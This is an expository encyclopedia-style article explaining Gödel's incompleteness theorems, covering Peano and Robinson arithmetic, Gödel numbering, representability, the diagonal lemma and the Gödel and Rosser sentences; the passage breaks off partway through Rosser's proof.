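# Gödel's incompleteness theorems and whether one formal theory can capture human mathematics

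## Formal theories, proof and truth

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic about the limits of what a set of axioms can prove. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel (1906–1978) published them in 1931. According to the first theorem, every consistent formal theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement undecided, meaning that the theory can prove neither the statement nor its negation. According to the second, no such theory can prove its own consistency. Serious opposition among working logicians ended after 1939, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. Philosophers still disagree about what the theorems imply for human reasoning, especially about whether a mathematician can do something that no fixed set of axioms, and therefore no computer program, can do.

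### What a formal theory is

A formal theory consists of a language, axioms, and rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. These must be exact enough for a program to check whether any given text is a proof. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The last line is a theorem. Logicians say that a theory "proves" a statement when such a list exists, whether or not anyone has written it down. Smith (2007) warns in *What Gödel's Theorems say*, the opening chapter of a logic textbook, that this usage differs from the everyday one. A theory's axioms may be doubtful or false, and a proof from false axioms does not establish that its last line is true.

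The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has the symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", the signs +, × and =, variables, and the usual logical signs: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then", ∀x for "for every number x" and ∃x for "there is a number x". The number 2 is SS0. Six axioms govern the basic operations:

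1. ∀x ¬(Sx = 0)
2. ∀x ∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y)
3. ∀x (x + 0 = x)
4. ∀x ∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y))
5. ∀x (x × 0 = 0)
6. ∀x ∀y (x × Sy = (x × y) + x)

The remaining axioms express mathematical induction. For every formula A(x), PA has the axiom [A(0) ∧ ∀x (A(x) → A(Sx))] → ∀x A(x). This means that if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has the property, the next one does too, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many of these axioms, but a program can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them.

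A derivation of 1 + 1 = 2 in PA takes five lines:

1. ∀x ∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y)), which is axiom 4.
2. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from line 1, with S0 for x and 0 for y.
3. ∀x (x + 0 = x), which is axiom 3.
4. S0 + 0 = S0, from line 3, with S0 for x.
5. S0 + S0 = SS0, from lines 2 and 4, by replacing equals with equals.

Checking this requires only matching symbols. General claims usually need induction as well. One example is the claim that 0 + x = x for every x, which differs from axiom 3 by having 0 on the left. It holds for 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 by axiom 3. If it holds for x, then 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx by axiom 4, so it holds for the next number too. By induction, it holds for every number.

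### Consistent, complete, sound

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if it proves or refutes every statement of its language, where refuting a statement means proving its negation. It is sound if all its theorems are true. Every sound theory is consistent, because a statement and its negation are never both true. No other implication holds between any two of these properties.

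This is easy to see in Robinson arithmetic, or Q, a weaker relative of PA devised by Raphael Robinson. Q has the six axioms above and a seventh, that every number except 0 is the successor of some number, but it has no induction. All seven axioms are true of the natural numbers, so Q is sound. Yet Q does not prove that 0 + x = x for every x. To see why, add two objects, a and b, to the natural numbers. Let each be its own successor, let a + n = a and b + n = b for every natural number n, and let x + a = b and x + b = a for every x, old or new. Multiplication can be defined so that all seven axioms hold in this enlarged structure. Anything Q proves must then hold there too, but 0 + a = b, so Q does not prove the claim. Q does not refute the claim either, because the claim is true of the natural numbers and Q is sound. Q is therefore incomplete.

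Q can be extended with an eighth axiom, ∃x ¬(0 + x = x), which means that 0 + x differs from x for some number x. The new theory is consistent, because the enlarged structure satisfies all eight axioms and no structure satisfies a contradiction. It is also unsound, because no natural number has this property. A consistent theory can therefore prove false statements about the natural numbers. This theory does so even though it also proves 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, and the corresponding equation for every other particular natural number.

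Completeness alone does not make a theory useful. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so adding 0 = S0 to Q gives a theory that is complete only because it proves every sentence and its negation. Some useful theories are both complete and sound. One is arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger published a procedure in 1930 that settles every statement in it, as the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite notes in his introduction to *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems*, an English translation of Gödel (1931).

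Logicians constantly use Q, PA and ZFC, which is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice and is stronger than both Q and PA. ZFC's axioms are about sets, and its only basic notion besides identity is membership, but statements about numbers can be translated into statements about sets. Smith describes one way to do this, which starts with the empty set and at each stage forms the set of all the sets formed so far. The resulting sequence, ∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}} and so on, has the structure of the natural numbers, and one can define addition and multiplication on it. ZFC proves the translation of every theorem of PA, and much else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics.

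### Sentences about some number and about every number

Two simple kinds of arithmetical sentence matter most for Gödel's theorems. A Σ1 ("sigma-one") sentence means that some number has a property that a finite calculation can confirm or rule out for any given number. An example is "some number greater than 1 equals the sum of the cubes of its digits". A search upward from 2 stops at 153, and the calculation 1 + 125 + 27 = 153 proves the sentence. Every true Σ1 sentence can be proved this way, and even Q can carry out the calculation, so Q proves all of them.

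A Π1 ("pi-one") sentence states that every number has a particular property, one that a program can check for any given number. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form, because a program can test any given even number by trying the smaller primes. A single counterexample would refute the conjecture, and Q could verify that counterexample, but no number of successful checks would prove the conjecture.

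Q refutes every false Π1 sentence, so any Π1 sentence that Q cannot refute is true. Goldbach's conjecture is a Π1 sentence, so showing that Q leaves it undecided would prove it. The sentence ∀x (0 + x = x) is a true Π1 sentence that Q leaves undecided, and the sentences Gödel constructed are also Π1.

### Theories and programs

For most purposes, a formal theory is interchangeable with a program that lists its theorems. Such a program can go through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, check whether each is a proof, and print the last line of every proof it finds. It eventually prints every theorem. Logicians call a set computably enumerable if some program can list its members.

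Conversely, any program that prints arithmetical sentences, perhaps forever, can be turned into a formal theory by a kind of trick that William Craig introduced in the 1950s. Whenever the program prints a sentence A at step n of its run, the theory includes the axiom "if n = n, then A". A checker can test whether a given sentence is one of these axioms by reading off n, running the program for n steps and checking whether it prints A at step n. Since n = n is provable, each printed sentence A follows from its axiom. The theorems are the printed sentences and their logical consequences.

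A mechanical procedure that lists a theory's theorems does not always provide a way to decide whether a given sentence is a theorem. If the sentence has not appeared after a million steps, it may appear later or never, and in general there is no way to tell which from the list. If the theory is complete and consistent, however, one can decide by waiting until either the sentence or its negation appears. A complete, sound theory of arithmetic would therefore have given mathematicians a mechanical method for answering every arithmetical question.

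Gödel could not state his result in these terms in 1931, because nobody yet had an exact definition of a mechanical procedure. Between 1934 and 1937, Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed definitions that turned out to be equivalent. In 1936, Stephen Kleene gave the first fully general form of the incompleteness theorem.

### Hilbert's hopes and Gödel's announcement

Gödel's theorems grew out of an attempt to put mathematics beyond doubt. Around 1920 the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer and, following him, Hermann Weyl attacked the ordinary use of infinite collections as unjustified. David Hilbert answered them in 1921 with a plan to "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics once and for all" (quoted in Zach, *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*). Mathematicians would first express all of classical mathematics in formal theories. They would then prove those theories consistent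 by what Hilbert called finitary means, which meant reasoning about concrete finite objects without appealing to a completed infinity.

This was a reasonable hope, because a formal proof is a finite string of symbols even when its subject is infinite. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach 2026) works through the easiest case, a theory that applies the axioms for successor, addition and multiplication only to particular numbers, without induction or the signs ∀ and ∃. Every formula is then an equation such as 5 + 7 = 2 × 6 or a combination of such equations, and calculation settles whether it is true. All the axioms are true, and the one rule of inference, which allows the step from A and "if A then B" to B, leads only from true formulas to true ones. So no proof can end in ¬(0 = 0). This theory is therefore consistent, because an inconsistent theory would prove every formula, including that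 one. For full arithmetic, Hilbert sought a method that would turn any proof of such a simple formula into a proof within this consistent part.

By 1928 Hilbert thought the work was nearly done. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna, he claimed that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had already proved the consistency of number theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*. Zach writes in *Kurt Gödel, 'Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme I'* that Hilbert also assumed the standard axioms of arithmetic were complete and asked for a proof.

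Gödel set out to contribute to this program. In a much later account, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007), he describes trying in the summer of 1930 to prove the consistency of analysis, the theory of the real numbers, using number theory alone. For this he needed a definition of arithmetical truth. He found that the language of arithmetic cannot supply one, because the definition would produce a version of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). But the language can define provability in a given theory, once one codes formulas and proofs as numbers. So the provable sentences and the true sentences cannot be the same, and if every provable sentence is true, some true sentence is not provable.

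Gödel told the philosopher Rudolf Carnap about the result in Vienna on 26 August 1930, and announced it on 7 September in a discussion at a conference in Königsberg. Von Neumann, who was in the audience, saw its importance at once. On 20 November he wrote to Gödel that he had found a remarkable corollary, the unprovability of consistency. Gödel had found it too and submitted his paper three days earlier. It appeared in January 1931. The proof covered a variant of the theory in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, and extensions of that variant.

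### What the theorems state

The first theorem, in its modern form, is that every consistent formal theory in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete. The axioms of Q provide enough arithmetic, and this form includes an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936. The proof also gives a mechanical procedure that takes a description of the theory and produces a Π1 sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. The second theorem, which requires slightly more arithmetic, is that a consistent theory of this kind does not prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency.

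Incompleteness alone is not remarkable. Smith imagines a departmental administrator's record of which students take which courses. If it has no entry for a student named Jo, it implies neither "Jo takes logic" nor its negation, but one more entry closes the gap. Similarly, Q cannot prove that 0 + x = x, but adding induction closes that gap. But if one adds Gödel's undecided sentence as a new axiom, the result is another formal theory with enough arithmetic, so the theorem applies again and yields a new undecided sentence. The same happens with an infinite list of new axioms, as long as a program can generate the list and the theory stays consistent.

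Gödel's theorem concerns provability in one given theory at a time. It does not show, as is commonly thought, that some truths can never be proved. Q does not prove that 0 + x = x for every x, but PA proves it in a few lines. Any sentence that one theory leaves undecided is provable in some other formal theory, if only because the sentence can be adopted as an axiom, though such a proof would not convince anyone who doubted the sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a more serious limit is that some arithmetical truths are unprovable even in ZFC, and proving them would take methods that mathematicians do not now regard as unproblematic. Methods accepted later may still prove such truths.

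The second theorem is also relative to a particular theory. PA does not prove its own consistency, but ZFC proves that PA is consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved it using only elementary reasoning and a form of induction that PA lacks.

Human mathematics as a whole is not obviously a formal theory. Mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before anyone wrote down the axioms of ZFC, and many set theorists now find axioms beyond ZFC plausible. If some program could list everything that humans could ever prove, human mathematics would amount to one formal theory. If that theory were consistent, there would be some arithmetical question that no human proof could ever settle. If no program could list everything humans could prove, human reasoning would exceed every machine. Gödel drew a similar either-or conclusion in a 1951 lecture, and the philosopher J. R. Lucas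 and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued that the theorems show that the mind exceeds every machine.

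## How formulas and proofs are coded as numbers

Sentences in the language of PA are about numbers, not formulas or proofs. To show that a theory of arithmetic is incomplete, Gödel needed an arithmetical sentence about what the theory proves. He therefore gave every formula and proof a number, so that a fact about proofs becomes a fact about numbers. He then showed that addition, multiplication and logic are enough to express such facts, and that the theory can prove them case by case.

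### Numbers for formulas

The coding starts with a number for each symbol. This assignment comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*:

| Symbol | 0 | S | + | × | = | ( | ) | → | ¬ | ∀ | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

Further variables get the numbers 13, 14 and so on. The signs ∧ and ∃ need no numbers, because A ∧ B can abbreviate ¬(A → ¬B), and ∃x A can abbreviate ¬∀x ¬A.

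The Gödel number of a string of n symbols is the product of the first n primes, in order, each raised to the number assigned to the corresponding symbol. The string "0=0" has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its Gödel number is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430. The string "S0=0" has the symbol numbers 2, 1, 5, 1, so its Gödel number is 2² × 3¹ × 5⁵ × 7¹ = 262,500. Logicians write ⌜A⌝ for the Gödel number of a formula A, so ⌜0=0⌝ is 2430.

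Decoding works because every number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way. For example, 262,500 = 2² × 3¹ × 5⁵ × 7¹, and the exponents 2, 1, 5, 1 stand for S, 0, =, 0. Some numbers code no string at all, such as 10 = 2 × 5, which skips the prime 3. Others code a string that is not a formula, such as 96 = 2⁵ × 3¹, which codes "=0". A program can distinguish these cases.

### Numbers for proofs

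A proof is a list of formulas, so the same method works again, with the codes of the formulas as the exponents. Here is a proof in PA that 1 + 0 = 1:

1. ∀x (x + 0 = x), which is axiom 3.
2. (∀x (x + 0 = x) → S0 + 0 = S0), a logical axiom: what holds of every number holds of 1.
3. S0 + 0 = S0, from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and A → B to B.

If the three lines have the codes a, b and c, the proof has the code 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ. The code of line 3 is 2² × 3¹ × 5³ × 7¹ × 11⁵ × 13² × 17¹ = 4,858,344,991,500, so the factor 5ᶜ alone has more than three trillion digits. Gödel's argument requires only that these numbers exist and that the rules for coding and decoding are mechanical, so nobody needs to write the numbers down.

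One number can code both a string and a list of formulas. For example, 2²⁴³⁰ codes both the list whose only entry is "0=0" and the string consisting of the variable with symbol number 2430. This causes no confusion, because no number codes both a formula and a proof. The code of a proof is always a row of variables when read as a string, and no formula consists only of variables.

### Storing a list without exponents

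PA's language has signs for addition and multiplication but none for powers. A fixed power can be written as a product, such as x × x × x for x³. But in 2ˣ the number of factors varies with x, so no single expression built from + and × works for every x. The natural definition is that y = 2ˣ if there is a list that starts with 1, in which each entry is double the one before, and which reaches y after x doublings. PA's variables stand for numbers, not lists, and coding the list as a number by prime powers would require exponentiation, the operation being defined.

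Gödel broke this circle with a function that he later named the beta function. It stores a whole list in two numbers, a and b, and uses only division with remainder:

β(a, b, i) = the remainder of a on division by 1 + (i + 1)b.

The pair a = 1331 and b = 6 encodes the formula "0=0", whose symbols have the numbers 1, 5 and 1. For i = 0, 1 and 2, the divisors are 7, 13 and 19. Dividing 1331 by these leaves the remainders 1, 5 and 1, since 1331 = 190 × 7 + 1 = 102 × 13 + 5 = 70 × 19 + 1.

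For any list, however long, there is a pair that stores it. The divisors must be larger than the entries, and no two of them may share a prime factor. The Chinese remainder theorem then guarantees that some number smaller than the product of the divisors, which is 7 × 13 × 19 = 1729 in the example, leaves the desired remainders. If two divisors share a factor, there may be no such number. With b = 3, the divisors would be 4, 7 and 10, and no number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 and remainder 0 when divided by 10, because it would have to be both odd and even.

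If b is a multiple of every number up to the length of the list, no two of the divisors share a prime factor. Suppose a prime p divided both 1 + (i + 1)b and 1 + (j + 1)b. Then p would divide their difference, (i − j)b, so it would divide b or i − j. Since i − j divides b, p would divide b in either case. Dividing 1 + (i + 1)b by p would then leave remainder 1, a contradiction. Gödel took b to be the factorial of the largest number among the entries and the length of the list. For the list 1, 5, 1, this gives b = 5! = 120, which is larger than necessary.

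PA's language is enough to define the beta function. The divisor 1 + (i + 1)b can be written as S(Si × b), and r is the remainder of a on division by m if r < m and ∃q (a = (q × m) + r). The condition r < m abbreviates ∃z (z + Sr = m).

Now y = 2ˣ has a definition in arithmetic: there are numbers a and b such that β(a, b, 0) = 1, β(a, b, i + 1) = 2 × β(a, b, i) for every i < x, and β(a, b, x) = y. For 2³ = 8, one such pair is a = 43,058 and b = 6, because 43,058 leaves the remainders 1, 2, 4 and 8 when divided by 7, 13, 19 and 25.

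The same method covers any step-by-step calculation, because its successive stages form a list. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses this language to define every computable function and relation on the natural numbers.

### Grammar and inference as arithmetic

With powers available, the rules of PA's grammar can be expressed in arithmetic. The basic operation is joining two strings. Let x ∗ y be the code of the string coded by x followed by the string coded by y. This operation moves the exponents in y's prime factorization onto the next primes not used in x. For example, 2 codes "0" and 96 = 2⁵ × 3 codes "=0", so the code of "0=0" is 2 ∗ 96 = 2 × 3⁵ × 5 = 2430.

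The single symbols "(", "→" and ")" have the codes 2⁶ = 64, 2⁸ = 256 and 2⁷ = 128. If x codes A and z codes B, then the code of (A → B) is 64 ∗ x ∗ 256 ∗ z ∗ 128. So modus ponens leads from the formulas coded by x and y to the formula coded by z exactly when

y = 64 ∗ x ∗ 256 ∗ z ∗ 128.

A rule of inference has become an equation between numbers.

Defining which numbers code formulas takes a little more work, because formulas can be of any length. Every formula is built from equations in a finite number of steps, each of which puts ¬ in front of a formula, joins two formulas with →, or puts ∀ and a variable in front of a formula. So n codes a formula if there is a finite list of numbers ending in n, in which each entry either codes an equation or comes from earlier entries by one of these steps. For example, the symbol ¬ has the code 2⁹ = 512, so the code of ¬0=0 is 512 ∗ 2430 = 2⁹ × 3¹ ×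 5⁵ × 7¹ = 33,600,000. The list 2430, 33,600,000 meets the condition, so 33,600,000 codes a formula.

Terms, the expressions on either side of an equation, are defined similarly. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Godel Numbering* code terms by pairs and triples of numbers instead of prime powers. The notes point out that there is also finite evidence when a number does not code a term, because an attempt to break the number into its parts gets stuck somewhere, and a finite list can record that attempt.

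The proof relation combines these pieces. A number m codes a proof in PA of the formula with code n if m codes a list of formulas, the last formula has code n, and each formula is an axiom or follows from two earlier ones by modus ponens. (Modus ponens can be the only rule if the logical axioms are chosen suitably.) Six of PA's axioms have fixed codes, so one can check for them by comparing numbers. To check for an induction axiom, one can try every smaller number as the code of the formula A(x) that the axiom is about, because the axiom contains A(x) and so has a larger code. The logical axioms also follow recognizable patterns.

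Gödel's 1931 paper builds up to the proof relation in 45 numbered definitions, starting with divisibility. Each search in these definitions has an upper limit, so a program that follows them always finishes. Adapting the definitions to another formal theory requires changing only the test for axioms.

### Representability

A formula that is true of the right numbers does not guarantee that a theory can prove anything about them. Gödel needed a stronger connection. Cheng (2020), in *On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, defines it as follows for relations between any number of arguments; with two arguments, a relation R is representable in a theory T if there is a formula φ(x, y) such that, for all numbers m and n,

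- if R holds between m and n, then T proves φ(m, n);
- if R does not hold between m and n, then T proves ¬φ(m, n).

Here φ(m, n) contains the numerals for m and n, which are 0 preceded by the appropriate number of S's.

Q already represents every relation that a program can decide. It manages this because it proves a few kinds of elementary fact about particular numbers. Grabmayr (2018), in *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings*, uses a theory with nothing but these facts as axioms. Let x ≤ y abbreviate ∃z (z + x = y). The facts are:

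- the correct value of every sum and every product of two particular numbers;
- that any two different numerals name different numbers;
- for each n, that every x ≤ n is one of 0, 1, …, n;
- for each n, that every x satisfies x ≤ n or n ≤ x.

Q proves the sums and products by repeating the steps of the proof that 1 + 1 = 2. To prove that 2 is not 5, suppose SS0 = SSSSS0. Two uses of axiom 2 give 0 = SSS0, which axiom 1 rules out.

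Proving the third kind of fact requires the seventh axiom of Q, that every number except 0 is a successor. Suppose x ≤ 1, so that z + x = S0 for some z. If x is not 0, x = Sy for some y, and axiom 4 gives S(z + y) = S0, so z + y = 0. If y were a successor, z + y would also be a successor, by axiom 4, and could not be 0. So y = 0 and x = 1. The argument for larger n repeats this step.

Using these facts, Q can prove or refute any formula about particular numbers in which every "for all" and "there is" has an upper bound. For example, a claim about every i < 3 reduces to the three cases i = 0, i = 1 and i = 2.

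Unbounded searches need another idea. The definition of y = 2ˣ begins "there are numbers a and b", with no limit on their size. One can prove in Q that 2³ = 8 by checking the pair 43,058 and 6. But trying many pairs and finding that none works does not prove that 2³ is not 9.

The solution is to search for both answers at once. If a program decides a relation, its run on any numbers ends in "yes" or "no", and some number codes a complete record of the run. A program needs only searches with a ceiling to check whether a number codes such a record. Let φ mean that some number w codes a record ending in "yes", and no number up to w codes a record ending in "no".

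If the correct answer is "yes", Q proves φ by checking the record w and every number below it. Suppose instead that the answer is "no", and let v code the record. Q proves that every w satisfies w ≤ v or v ≤ w. If w ≤ v, there are finitely many cases, and in each Q proves that w does not code a record ending in "yes". If v ≤ w, then v is a number up to w that codes a record ending in "no", so w fails the second half of the condition. Q therefore proves ¬φ.

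If a consistent formal theory represents a relation by φ, a program can decide the relation by listing the theory's theorems until φ(m, n) or ¬φ(m, n) appears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every such theory that contains Q therefore represents the same relations as Q, up to the strongest set theories.

### Proof and provability

A program can check proofs, so for any formal theory T there is a formula Prf_T(x, y) that represents in Q the relation "x codes a proof in T of the formula with code y". If m is the code of the three-line proof above, then Q proves Prf_PA(m, 4,858,344,991,500). If a number n does not code a proof of that formula in PA, then Q proves ¬Prf_PA(n, 4,858,344,991,500).

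The provability predicate Prov_T(y) abbreviates ∃x Prf_T(x, y). It means that some number codes a proof in T of the formula with code y. Substituting the code of a particular formula for y gives a Σ1 sentence. If T proves A, then some number codes a proof of A in T. Q proves that this number codes such a proof, so Q proves Prov_T(⌜A⌝).

If T does not prove A, it does not follow that Q proves ¬Prov_T(⌜A⌝). Q does prove ¬Prf_T(0, ⌜A⌝), ¬Prf_T(1, ⌜A⌝), ¬Prf_T(2, ⌜A⌝) and so on for every number, but these infinitely many theorems do not together imply the general statement. Similarly, Q proves 0 + x = x for each particular number x but does not prove the single statement that it holds for every x.

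A program can check a supposed proof in finitely many steps. To find a proof of a given formula, however, it must try 0, 1, 2 and so on as the code of a proof, and this search never ends if the formula is not a theorem.

No cleverer method could replace this search in the case of PA. Suppose some program could decide whether PA proves any given sentence. Then a program could also decide whether a number n has the following property: n codes a formula A(x), and PA does not prove A(n). PA would represent this property by some formula D(x), which has a code d. There are two possibilities:

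- PA proves D(d). Then d does not have the property, so by representability PA also proves ¬D(d), and PA is inconsistent.
- PA does not prove D(d). Then d has the property, so by representability PA does prove D(d), which is a contradiction.

The theorems of PA are computably enumerable, but if PA is consistent, no program can decide whether a given sentence is one of them. It follows that no program can calculate, from a formula alone, an upper limit on the size of its shortest proof, if it has one. In Gödel's paper, provability is the 46th definition, right after the proof relation, and it is the only one of the 46 that involves an unbounded search.

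### What is arbitrary in the coding

The choice of numbers for the symbols makes no difference, and neither does the use of primes. Grabmayr and Visser (2020), in *Self-reference Upfront*, describe a method that needs no factorization. It lists all strings from shortest to longest, with strings of the same length in alphabetical order, and numbers each string by its place.

The coding does have to be mechanical. Grabmayr illustrates this with a numbering that gives even numbers to the theorems of a theory and odd numbers to all other expressions. Every expression gets its own number, and an expression is a theorem exactly when its number is even, which is trivial to check. But no program can number a sentence this way without first finding out whether it is a theorem, so the difficulty of recognizing theorems is now in the coding.

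Less obviously artificial numberings can cause the same trouble. For certain theories, Grabmayr constructs a numbering in which theorems are still easy to recognize and a program can compute the code of any compound expression except a negation from the codes of its parts. Grabmayr therefore requires that a program can recognize which numbers are codes, and can compute the code of any compound expression, including a negation, from the codes of its parts. A program can translate between any two numberings that meet these requirements, so a question that is decidable under one is decidable under the other. Grabmayr also proves that Gödel's second theorem holds for all such numberings.

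Some details depend on the choice of coding. With the prime-power coding, no formula can contain the numeral for its own code, because the numeral for n has n + 1 symbols and any string that long has a code greater than n. But in some other mechanical numberings, every formula A(x) has a number n that is the code of A(n). Logicians usually dismiss these numberings as contrived, on the grounds that a formula should have a larger code than any of its parts. Grabmayr and Visser show that such numberings can meet this requirement if numerals are written in a more compact notation, similar to binary. With the ordinary coding and ordinary numerals, a sentence about its own code has to pick out that number by a description, as Gödel's undecidable sentence does.

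## Building a sentence the theory cannot decide

Once arithmetic can express provability in a theory T, the next step is to find a sentence that is true exactly when T does not prove it. With the ordinary coding, no sentence can contain the numeral for its own code, so it must describe that number in another way. The philosopher W. V. Quine found an English sentence that picks itself out without the words "this sentence". Adapted to provability, it becomes:

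"Becomes an unprovable sentence when written after its own quotation" becomes an unprovable sentence when written after its own quotation.

This is a claim about the result of writing the phrase in quotation marks after its own quotation. That result is the displayed sentence itself. Gödel did something similar with formulas and numbers.

### The diagonal lemma

In arithmetic, applying a formula to its own code takes the place of writing a phrase after its own quotation. Let diag(n) be the code of B(n) if n codes a formula B(x), and 0 otherwise. For example, the formula "x=0" has the code 2¹¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,488,320, so diag(2,488,320) is the code of the false sentence 2,488,320 = 0, whose left side is written as a 0 preceded by 2,488,320 S's.

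A program can compute diag by decoding the number, substituting the numeral and coding the result. There is therefore a Σ1 formula Δ(x, y) for "y = diag(x)". It means that some number w codes a record of the computation of diag(x) ending in y, and no number up to w codes a record of it ending in any other result. If diag(n) = m, then Q proves

∀y (Δ(n, y) ↔ y = m),

where ↔ means "if and only if". The proof compares w with the code of the actual record, just like the earlier proof that Q represents every relation a program can decide.

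The diagonal lemma states that for every formula A(x) there is a sentence D such that Q proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). One constructs D in three steps:

1. Let B(x) be the formula ∀y (Δ(x, y) → A(y)), which means that diag(x) has the property A.
2. Let k be the code of B(x).
3. Let D be B(k), which is the sentence ∀y (Δ(k, y) → A(y)).

Since k codes B(x), diag(k) is the code of B(k), which is D. So Q proves ∀y (Δ(k, y) ↔ y = ⌜D⌝). Replacing Δ(k, y) with y = ⌜D⌝ in D gives ∀y (y = ⌜D⌝ → A(y)), which is logically equivalent to A(⌜D⌝). Hence Q proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝), and so does every theory that contains Q.

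The construction is not circular because, as *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) points out, one writes the formula first and substitutes its code afterwards. D contains the numeral for k, not for its own code, and describes how to get from k to that code.

Even logicians often find this proof hard to grasp intuitively. Serény, in *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, traces it to Grelling's puzzle about adjectives. Call an adjective heterological if it does not describe itself. "Long" is heterological because it is a short word, but "short" is not. The adjective "heterological" is heterological exactly if it is not, which is a contradiction. The same puzzle can be stated with formulas instead of adjectives, where a formula describes itself if it is true of its own code. Replacing "is not true" with "is not provable" removes the contradiction and gives a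 sentence that is true exactly if it is not provable.

Gödel proved the lemma only for provability, the case he needed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap was apparently the first to find the general version, in 1934.

### Gödel's sentence

Let T be any formal theory that contains Q. Applying the lemma to the formula ¬Prov_T(x) gives a sentence G_T such that Q proves

G_T ↔ ¬Prov_T(⌜G_T⌝).

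Written out, G_T is ∀y (Δ(k, y) → ¬Prov_T(y)), where k is now the code of the corresponding formula B(x). It means that no number codes a proof in T of the sentence with code diag(k). It is a Π1 sentence because a program can check whether any given numbers code the relevant records and proofs.

**If T is consistent, T does not prove G_T.** Suppose that T proves G_T, and let p be the code of a proof. Then Q proves Prf_T(p, ⌜G_T⌝) by calculation, and therefore Prov_T(⌜G_T⌝). T contains Q, so T proves Prov_T(⌜G_T⌝) too. But T also proves ¬Prov_T(⌜G_T⌝), which follows from G_T and the equivalence G_T ↔ ¬Prov_T(⌜G_T⌝). So T is inconsistent.

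**If T is 1-consistent, T does not refute G_T.** Suppose that T proves ¬G_T. By the equivalence, T proves Prov_T(⌜G_T⌝), a Σ1 sentence meaning that some number codes a proof of G_T. A 1-consistent theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including false Σ1 sentences. So T does not prove G_T, and no number codes a proof of it. T has therefore proved a false Σ1 sentence, contradicting 1-consistency.

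Gödel assumed a stronger condition that he called ω-consistency. A theory is ω-consistent if there is no formula A(x) for which it proves ∃x A(x) and also proves ¬A(0), ¬A(1), ¬A(2) and so on for every number. The proof needs this only when A(x) is a property that a program can check, and this weaker condition is called 1-consistency.

Consistency alone does not guarantee that a theory cannot decide its Gödel sentence. Assadi and Salehi (2020) show this in *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* with a theory that refutes its own Gödel sentence. Let T be PA with the additional axiom ¬Con(PA), which says that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is T, because by the second incompleteness theorem PA does not prove Con(PA). But T proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that T, which has all of PA's axioms, is inconsistent too. T also proves that an inconsistent theory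 proves every sentence. So T proves Prov_T(⌜G_T⌝), and hence ¬G_T, although G_T has no proof in T.

A consistent theory can be wrong in this way because its axioms may hold in structures other than the natural numbers, such as the structure that satisfies Q and has the additional objects a and b. In any structure that satisfies PA and ¬Con(PA), some additional object, larger than every natural number, meets the arithmetical conditions for coding a proof of G_T. This object is not a natural number, so it does not code an actual list of formulas.

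According to Cheng, if a theory T contains PA, then G_T is undecidable exactly when T remains consistent after Con(T) is added as an axiom. This condition is much weaker than ω-consistency but stronger than the consistency of T.

### Rosser's change to the predicate

PA + ¬Con(PA) also decides many variants of G_T that are more complicated, such as a sentence equivalent to "neither this sentence nor its negation is provable". Assadi and Salehi consider all sentences that a theory proves equivalent to some combination, using "not", "and" and "if … then", of claims that the sentence itself, its negation and similar compounds are provable. Since PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that every sentence is provable in it, it proves each of these claims, and therefore proves or refutes the combination and the sentence equivalent to it.

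In 1936 Rosser found a way around this by taking the order of proofs into account. Rosser's predicate, Prov*_T(x), is

∃y [Prf_T(y, x) ∧ ∀z (z ≤ y → ¬Prf_T(z, neg(x)))],

where neg(x) is the code of the negation of the formula coded by x. With the prime-power coding, neg(x) is 512 ∗ x. The predicate means that the formula has a proof, and that no proof of its negation has a smaller code. If T is consistent, Prov_T and Prov*_T are true of exactly the same numbers, because a provable formula's negation has no proof at all. But T may be unable to prove that they agree.

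The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R_T such that Q proves R_T ↔ ¬Prov*_T(⌜R_T⌝). If T is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes R_T:

- Suppose that T proves R_T, and let p code a proof. Since T is consistent, none of the numbers 0, 1, …, p codes a proof of ¬R_T. Q proves this by checking them one by one, so Q proves Prov*_T(⌜R_T⌝). By the equivalence, T proves ¬R_T, which contradicts its consistency.
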